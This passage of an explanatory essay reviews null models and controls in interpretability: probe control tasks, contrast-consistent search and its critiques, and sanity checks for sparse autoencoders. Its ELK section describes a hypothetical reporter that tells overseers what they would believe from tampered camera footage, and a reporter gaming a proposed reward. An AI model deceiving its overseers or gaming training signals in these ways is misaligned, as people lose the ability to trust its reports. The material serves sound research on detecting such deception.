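where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. No probe can reduce the uncertainty below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

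But the same reasoning makes mutual information almost useless for studying networks. Computation cannot add information about the tag that was not in the sentence. If different sentences always produce different activations, computation does not lose any either, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does, whether or not the network is trained. A random network that gives different sentences different activations would have the same score, so mutual information fails the null-model test by definition.

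Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a network with a control that represents only the word, not its context. For English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence, left 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT's activations left 0.23. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or negative. In theory the gain cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because even strong probes fall short of the ideal when training data is limited.

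A layer may contain information that is hard to extract, and most people who use probes care how hard it is. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but they don't offer one. Selectivity can serve as a rough warning that a probe is strong enough to learn the task on its own, but it doesn't measure how much grammar a layer contains.

### The control also depends on the network

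Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the language model GPT-2 by repeating the control task after replacing the model's weights with random ones. They used two ordinary probes and also prompting, where they trained 200 artificial "words" to put in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

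| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Neural probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Success on random tags depends on the network that supplies the activations as well as on the probe. The neural probe scored 69.6% on these tags when the network was trained and 45.7% when its weights were random. Training evidently makes words easier to identify from the activations, which helps a probe memorise them. Selectivity can therefore be low because the probe is powerful or because the network represents word identity clearly.

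The two kinds of control can also rank methods in opposite orders. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, which suggests it is the most prone to learning the task by itself. But on the random network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while both probes learn a good deal. Li and colleagues rely on the random-network result and conclude that prompting learns the least by itself. However, prompting works through the network's own layers, and random layers may disrupt it more than they disrupt an external probe, so its low score there doesn't reliably measure how little it can learn either.

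### A control built around a particular shortcut

Researchers now adapt control tasks to whatever a probe might exploit in their own data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out intermediate steps before answering a question. They inserted the activations from each point in these steps, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A minority of the activations led to the right answer. They then trained linear probes to predict from an activation whether it would do so.

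For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing yields 0.5. But activations from early steps succeed more often than those from later steps, so a probe could score well by estimating only how far along the steps an activation came from.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around position:

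- In the origin control, all activations at the same position receive one random label, just as every occurrence of a word did in the control for part-of-speech tags. Probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615, so selectivity was 0.221.
- In the within-position control, the real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random. Probes reached 0.552, so selectivity was 0.284.

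The within-position control tests whether a probe is only estimating position, because such a probe would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The control doesn't rule out every shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between success and the question. A probe that only recognised easy questions could still score higher on the real labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, advises researchers to report control tasks, prefer simple probes and compare results with probes trained on random representations. It takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is too strong, because the control itself depends on the network. The survey also cautions that a network may never use information that a probe can find, so it recommends changing the activations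 and checking whether the network's behaviour changes too.

### A degenerate solution on paper: the human simulator

So far the researcher has had correct labels for the real task, but the most important questions in alignment research may be ones for which nobody has such labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using a model that predicts what cameras will record. A planning program uses the model to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions might tamper with the cameras, so that a diamond appears safe in its vault after a thief has taken it. To predict the footage correctly, the model may well have to represent the tampering in its activations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get that information out.

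An obvious approach is to train a reporter, a component that reads the model's activations and answers questions about what happened. People can supply the training answers for situations they understand. But at least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly. *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the intended one direct translation, because it translates the model's internal representation of events into terms people understand. The other is the human simulator, which works out what a person would see on the cameras and what they would conclude from it.

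As long as people judge every training situation correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, the number that training tries to minimise. Once the tampering is good enough to fool people, direct translation gives the answer that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator gives the answer that it is safe.

The human simulator is a hypothetical degenerate solution, but it is enough to show that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a truthful reporter.

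ARC later used the same kind of argument against proposed repairs. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's activations, since a simulated human who sees only the footage might give uniform answers. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that earns this reward without reporting what the model has represented. It uses the activations as a random number to pick one of the events that a person would consider compatible with the footage, so its answers vary with the activations.

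### Searching for truth without labels

If the human simulator fits because of human labels, one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to separate true from false statements without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

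CCS starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns each into a contrast pair, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations. The two sets of activations differ in an obvious way, because one follows "Yes" and the other "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average of the "Yes" set from each of its members and does the same for the "No" set. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

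L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. Burns and colleagues point out that this term alone has a degenerate solution, because a probe that always gives 0.5 satisfies it perfectly. The second term penalises that solution by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to zero. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

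Even when a probe separates true statements from false ones, the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". If a probe gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one, reversing all its outputs leaves the loss at zero. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on the test questions and kept the higher figure.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and balancing their answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of direct answers from UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was some evidence that CCS could find correct answers even when a model's output was misleading.

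### How good are untrained probes?

The direct answers are a strong simple baseline, but they don't show how well a probe would do if it had learned nothing from CCS. Fabien Roger added that comparison in 2023, using two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

Roger first tested probes with random, untrained weights. They averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so comparing CCS with the usual 50% baseline made it look better than it was.

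Random probes average 75% partly because the scoring rule keeps the higher of a probe's accuracy and its accuracy with every answer flipped, so a probe that is right 25% of the time scores 75%. Without that rule, random probes would average 50%, because every direction is as likely to come up as its opposite. But on 400 test questions, the rule would raise the average for coin-flip answers only to about 52%. To average 75%, random directions must typically land 25 points above or below 50%. Correct and incorrect answers must therefore differ so much in these activations that even a random direction picks up much of the difference.

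Roger then looked for other directions that worked by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, a probe trained on all the datasets together dropped from 92% to 91% accuracy when it could no longer use the first direction. The 20 directions and many of their combinations seemed to be candidates for the truth feature, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features would have the logical structure of truth.

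The third test used a constant guess as the degenerate solution. If a probe gives the same probability p to every text, its loss is

L(p) = p² + (2p − 1)².

The derivative, 2p + 4(2p − 1) = 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. A probe that has found a direction with the structure of truth should have a much lower loss on new questions, but the trained probes sometimes had a test loss above 0.2. They often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, with high confidence. Their answers were still mostly right because they tended to rate the correct one as more likely. Their high accuracy therefore didn't depend on the logical consistency that was supposed to explain it.

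Some of Roger's results favoured CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each, so CCS had found something the datasets share rather than a different quirk in each. CCS also clearly beat the random probes.

Collin Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% is a large improvement because it cuts the number of errors by a factor of five. He agreed that future work should report the random baseline, but doubted that it would be so high for most models and datasets. The 20 directions didn't seem worrying either. If true and false statements form two well-separated groups in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them, and the resulting probes may give nearly the same answers. The 20 directions would matter if they disagreed about new questions, but Roger had not shown that they did.

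Burns found support for this in another of Roger's experiments. Removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, brought both CCS and the probe trained with labels down to chance. To Burns this suggested that there was only one truth-like feature. Another reader tried the same operation on artificial data with two independent dimensions, each of which predicted the label, and it also left no useful linear classifier. When two groups have the same average, a linear classifier usually can't separate them well, however many features distinguished them before, so the experiment couldn't show whether there was one feature or two.

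### Arbitrary features also fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went further and built degenerate solutions that disagree with the truth. They proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any way of dividing the questions into two groups. Let h(q) be 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, for any reason at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

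p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, which is the best possible loss. The probe's answer to each question is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q), and this can have nothing to do with truth.

A second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. Any trained probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers. Wherever the original probe's answer to a question differs from the chosen one, the altered probe replaces p with 1 − p for both texts in the pair. The sum of the two probabilities is then as far from 1 as before, but on the other side. Farquhar and colleagues use a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, so the altered probe has exactly the same loss as the original.

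These theorems establish that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. For a well-chosen model, truth might still be the easiest feature to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distractions to the text and checked what the probes learned. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They compared CCS with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, neither of which uses the logical structure of truth. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

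In one experiment, each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA, k-means and CCS had all been accurate on the ordinary prompts, but with the random words added, their accuracy on the reviews was about 50%. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by their last word. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and a substantial number of those matched the word perfectly.

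The probe in the proof responds to the combination of the label and the random word. It gives a high number to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low number to the other two combinations. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts in a contrast pair equal probabilities, because they end in the same random word. The intended probe also responds to a combination, because "positive" is true of a good review and "negative" is true of a bad one. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but can leave such combinations in place, and the loss does not favor the one that involves the review.

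A more realistic distraction was someone else's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. This looks much like a human simulator, though Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may simply be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end. A version of the model T5 trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

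In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice's answers on example texts but not on the text being classified. The task was to name a text's topic, and Alice answered the examples correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on all topics, so this distraction worked less reliably than the others.

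Farquhar and colleagues also trained a probe with correct labels as a positive control. It worked well in all these experiments, so the distractions had not removed the right answer from the activations. The unlabelled methods failed because something else was more prominent. Even when CCS succeeds, its loss may contribute little. CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although only CCS uses the logic of negation.

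A stricter loss might exclude the random words. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs. Representing those beliefs helps a language model predict text by people who disagree, and they can be as consistent as the model's own. This is a conjecture about future methods, whereas the theorems apply only to the CCS loss.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the CCS loss, and some interpret the probe's output as belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes this output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues shows that a low loss alone cannot justify that interpretation. Other work, such as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), aims to make CCS better understood and more applicable.

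*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) proposes a newer method, ICM, that also uses no outside labels, and includes a test designed to make it fail. The researchers generated pairs of poems and, in each pair, counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model could not infer the sun rule from what it knew about good poetry, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

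That is the right result for a metric that compares ICM's answers with the rule. The researchers recognised the failure because they had written the rule themselves. Such methods are harder to use on questions that nobody can answer, because researchers would have no correct answers to check against, and answers based on the wrong concept could look just like answers based on the right one.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test data hide this problem. In most of these datasets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. For each condition, they built datasets that violate it. They then tested methods that use no labels and methods trained on easy questions that were meant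 to carry over to hard ones. No method performed reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only in part.

Better tests need models in which researchers already know what there is to find. Farquhar and colleagues called for such testbeds in 2023, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is a recent attempt to build them. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular problem. If researchers know what a model conceals, they can use that model as a positive control and check whether a method recovers the hidden knowledge or only the most prominent feature.

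## Do quality scores for sparse autoencoders fall when the parts are random?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also searches a network's activations without labels, but it looks for thousands of features at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one thing the network represents, such as Arabic script or legal language. They judge SAEs by several scores, which they can test with two kinds of null model. The first is an ordinary SAE trained on a network with random weights, and the second is an SAE with random parts trained on an ordinary network. Both have scored close to normal, though how close depends on the score and on how much was actually random.

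### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each neuron in a network supplies one number in a layer's activations. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to study individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, which is a combination of neurons, and the features rarely interfere because only a few are active at a time.

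An SAE tries to recover those directions. Let x be the activations at one layer, a list of n numbers. The SAE's encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each of m features, where m is usually many times larger than n, and sets negative strengths to zero. A feature fires on an input if its strength is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. The directions together form the SAE's dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

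‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ balances the two terms. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

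No term in the loss measures whether the learned features match the ones the network uses. Suppose a network uses one direction for "red" and a perpendicular one for "square", and the training text mentions almost nothing but red squares. Two separate features of strength 1 reconstruct a red square perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" feature that points halfway between them also reconstructs it perfectly, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss therefore favours the merged feature, even though the network represents the two ideas separately.

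We can see the error in this made-up case because we know the two directions in advance. For a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check a dictionary against. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but it did not generally agree with how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on inspecting features by hand, counting how often features fired, checking the reconstruction error and experimenting with toy data whose true features they knew.

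### The 2023 check on a random network

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, built as a transformer, the standard architecture for such models. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 features. One member of the team rated features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for the features, rated at various levels of activity, and 0 for the neurons.

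Good ratings alone could not show that the features reflected the network rather than its input text. Arabic text differs from English text before any network processes it, and this difference may remain in the activations whatever the network does. To see how much came from the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

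Many of the new features fired on a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model treats as one unit), such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. They compared the features by hand rather than with a score, but they published the features of both networks so that readers could repeat the comparison.

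Bricken and colleagues' other argument used information that the SAE had never received, because an SAE learns only from the activations at one layer and not from what the rest of the network does with them. When they switched off the feature for Arabic script, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they forced such features to stay on, the network wrote text that matched the features' interpretations. Patterns in the input text alone can't explain these effects, which depend on how the later part of the network uses the features.

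### Automatic scores on larger models

Nobody can inspect every feature of a large SAE by hand, so researchers use auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model predicts where a feature fires from a written description of it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores would also separate a trained network from a random one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of the model:

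- The trained version was the ordinary model.
- One randomised version had every weight replaced by a random number. The numbers for each matrix had the same mean and variance as the original weights.
- Another randomised version was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token.
- The "step 0" version was the model as it stood before training began.
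- The noise control kept the trained weights but received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared, so the same token never had the same embedding twice.

Heap and colleagues took 100 features from every SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, describe each one. Using only the description, the same model then judged whether the feature fired on the tokens marked in a text. Across model sizes and layers, the trained and randomised versions' scores were much closer to each other than to the noise control's. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect that features in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes them easier to recognise from a description.

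They also compared explained variance, a standard measure of reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the average scores 0. Here, too, the randomised versions were broadly closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The scale of the random weights also mattered. On some measures, the versions whose weights matched the scale of the trained ones resembled the trained model more than the step 0 version did.

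The noise control helps explain the result. Apart from the ordinary model, it was the only version with fully trained weights, yet it had the worst auto-interpretability scores, while the version in which everything was random did well. A high score seems to require a stable link between a token and its vector. Random embeddings provide this link because they give the word "papers" the same vector every time. An SAE can then devote a feature to that vector, and a language model can easily describe the feature.

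Heap and colleagues checked that their SAEs had received enough training. Ten times as much data gave similar results for two of the models, and so did dictionaries of several sizes. They also built a deliberately poor SAE for the model with a billion parameters. It had 2 features per activation dimension and 4 active at once, while their usual SAEs had 64 per dimension and 32 active at once. Explained variance clearly distinguished the poor SAE from the normal one, but its auto-interpretability scores stayed close to those of the normal one. The scores did drop sharply in the later layers when an SAE for the same model was trained on only a million tokens.

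### A measure that separates the networks

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks were producing simpler features, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the examples on which a feature fired most strongly, calculated each token's share of its total activation, and computed the entropy of those shares, as Efficient MPRT does for the values in a saliency map. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

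In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised versions it tended to stay lower. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature at layer 8 fired on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. A feature at layer 12 of the step 0 version fired on "trainers" in text about tennis coaches, medical training simulators and running shoes. The random network's feature followed the spelling, so it can still do well on a score that checks only whether someone can predict where it fires.

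Entropy is no better as a quality score by itself, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. Combining entropy with auto-interpretability gives the clearest separation. Features from the noise control had high entropy and low auto-interpretability scores, while in the randomised versions these scores fell as entropy rose. Only the trained model also had features that were high on both, which fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

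This comparison works on whole sets of features. A single-token feature alone doesn't show that a network is random, since one of the trained model's sample features fired on the word "security". Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token features in their trained model when the dictionary was small. With a larger dictionary, for example, a feature for the letter P split into several that fired on P in different contexts. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and say it doesn't measure abstractness directly.

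### Why a random network has features at all

The randomised versions still receive real text, and Heap and colleagues argue that random weights can preserve much of its structure. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few directions plus noise,

x = Dz + ε,

where the columns of D are the directions, z holds their strengths, most of them close to zero, and ε is the noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

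Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

W changes the directions but not the strengths z. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore look for the same sparse features as one trained on x, even if W is random.

A real network also applies steps such as ReLU, for which this equation doesn't hold exactly. Heap and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five directions active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs could describe it far more sparsely than random noise with the same mean and variance. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, because the noise had also become easier to describe sparsely. In a similar experiment, word vectors became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. A random network may create some of the apparent structure as well as preserve it. Heap and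 colleagues leave open which effect is more important in Pythia.

Whether the random network counts as a degenerate case depends on the claim being tested. Its activations contain a regular pattern for "trainers", so it is consistent with the claim that an SAE finds regularities in activations. But every feature the SAE finds in it is a counterexample to the claim that features reveal something the network learned. The same problem arose with Hewitt and Liang's probes, which identified words from the activations of a network with random weights.

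One researcher who trains SAEs replied to the paper in a similar way, noting that single-token features are the easiest to describe and that all the example features shown for the random networks were of this kind. The researcher also pointed to a feature from a trained network that fires according to a word's position in the text, and did not expect to find one like it in a random network. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but not of the average auto-interpretability score, in which the feature for "trainers" counts as much as a feature that depends on training.

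Heap and colleagues came to a similar view. In an early version of their paper, they took the result to suggest that SAEs offer limited insight into the computations a network has learned. In the conclusion of a later version, they write that the result "does not imply that SAEs trained on real models fail" to learn meaningful features, and that the limitation lies in how SAEs are currently evaluated.

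### SAEs with frozen parts

Random networks can't test every score. One common score measures how much worse the network predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. Heap and colleagues point out that this makes sense only for the trained model, since a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement. Testing scores that depend on the network's behaviour requires a working network and a broken SAE.

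An early comparison of this kind, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that learned features had higher auto-interpretability scores than random directions. A bare random direction is a weak opponent, however, because nothing around it has been trained to make use of it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the comparison harder by fixing one part of an SAE at random values and training the rest:

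- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting position must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is free to learn.
- In the frozen encoder, each feature's strength is based on a random direction in the activations. Training sets only the threshold for firing and the directions in the decoder.

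They trained these SAEs on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. At the layer of Gemma they studied most, the activations have 2,304 dimensions and each dictionary has 73,728 features. Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, they used two scores that depend on particular concepts.

Sparse probing measures how well individual features identify a concept, such as positive sentiment or the language of a text. For each concept, the researchers pick the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a probe on that feature alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A variant uses the best five features.

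Causal editing measures whether changing features changes one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers encode the word "Paris" and replace some of its feature strengths with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the network outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

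The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

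### How close is a match?

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The 0.69 for probing fits the frozen decoder's result, but that baseline scores only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 for editing fits the soft-frozen decoder's, which scores only 0.66 on probing.

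The probing result is the most damaging to its metric. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy that the frozen decoder recovers is

(0.69 − 0.5) / (0.72 − 0.5) = 0.19 / 0.22, or about 86%.

Learning the directions therefore accounts for only about a seventh of what the trained SAE achieves above chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because the dictionary is so large. Among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one. But freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, and probing uses only the feature strengths, which come from the encoder. When the encoder is frozen instead, performance falls to about 62% of what the trained SAE achieves above chance, which is still a lot for features whose firing depends on random directions.

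The frozen decoder is also not entirely random. For the version that scored 0.69, the researchers drew the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so the dictionary already contained information about the directions in which the activations vary most. Directions drawn without that information scored 0.67 on probing and explained 0.43 of the variance instead of 0.57.

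Auto-interpretability has a similar problem. The score depends on where a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and the baseline that scores almost as high as the trained SAE has a trained encoder. A frozen random encoder is the fairer test, and it lowers the average score. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Some features of the frozen SAEs still look convincing, with descriptions such as "names of sports teams", so a few good examples are weak evidence of how an SAE was trained.

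For causal editing, the relevant floor is again 0.5, though for a different reason. An edit that did nothing would never change the intended fact and would always leave the others alone, so its two rates would be 0 and 1, which average 0.5. At layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over that floor, and the frozen encoder's 0.641 keeps about 64%. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, all the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.54, including those of the fully trained SAEs. Near-ties at these layers are weak evidence on whether learned features are better than random ones, because even the trained SAE does hardly better than an edit with no effect. The test would need a positive control, such as an edit known to work.

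The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall. Its explained variance is 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE, and is as high as that of a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design. But each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is a loose restriction. The starting direction accounts for at least 0.8² = 64% of the squared length, so up to 36% can lie in any perpendicular direction that training finds useful. A soft-frozen direction can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

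Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn in much the same way. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. They calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The baseline therefore cannot reproduce the true features closely, but it may still have learned something about them, since a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance.

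Their own experiments with tighter limits suggest that the small learned part accounts for much of the performance. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, less than 10% of the squared length is free to change, yet explained variance is 0.69, compared with 0.43 when the same kind of random directions are completely frozen. Freezing them also lowers the editing score from 0.68 to 0.56, but probing accuracy rises slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Probing is therefore the only score in this comparison that shows no sign of depending on whether the directions were learned.

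The statistical tests are another reason to treat the scores separately. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three random seeds and tested whether the fully trained version was better than each frozen one. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

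Korznikov and colleagues use the five-feature probes to address the possibility that small groups of SAE features match single concepts even if individual features do not. Across the models and layers they tested, the best frozen SAE was between 3.0% and 7.9% less accurate than the trained one. They add that researchers usually label and edit features one at a time, so an SAE that made sense only in groups would not support this use.

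They also tried completely random SAEs on CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and looked at the photographs that activated rare features. At two of the four layers, some trained features represented clearer concepts than the random ones, but at the other two, many trained features were also ambiguous. They made this comparison by eye, but no part of the SAE was trained, unlike in the three main baselines.

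### Reconstruction when the true features are known

The clearest evidence against explained variance comes from artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, with random strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 features with about 20 active at a time, matching the data. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

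In the simplest case, where every true feature was equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic case, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, explained variance was 0.71. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 297 features (9%) and the JumpReLU SAE recovered 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most common.

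The second result is better than the 9% figure suggests. If the 297 recovered features were the most common ones, they would account for about 60% of all the times a feature was active in the data. An SAE that found them would describe much of the data well, though it would miss nearly every rare feature, and those may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for. This reasoning doesn't apply to the case with equally common features, where the SAEs reconstructed two thirds of the variance with almost none of the right directions. Reconstruction at that level therefore does not require finding the true features.

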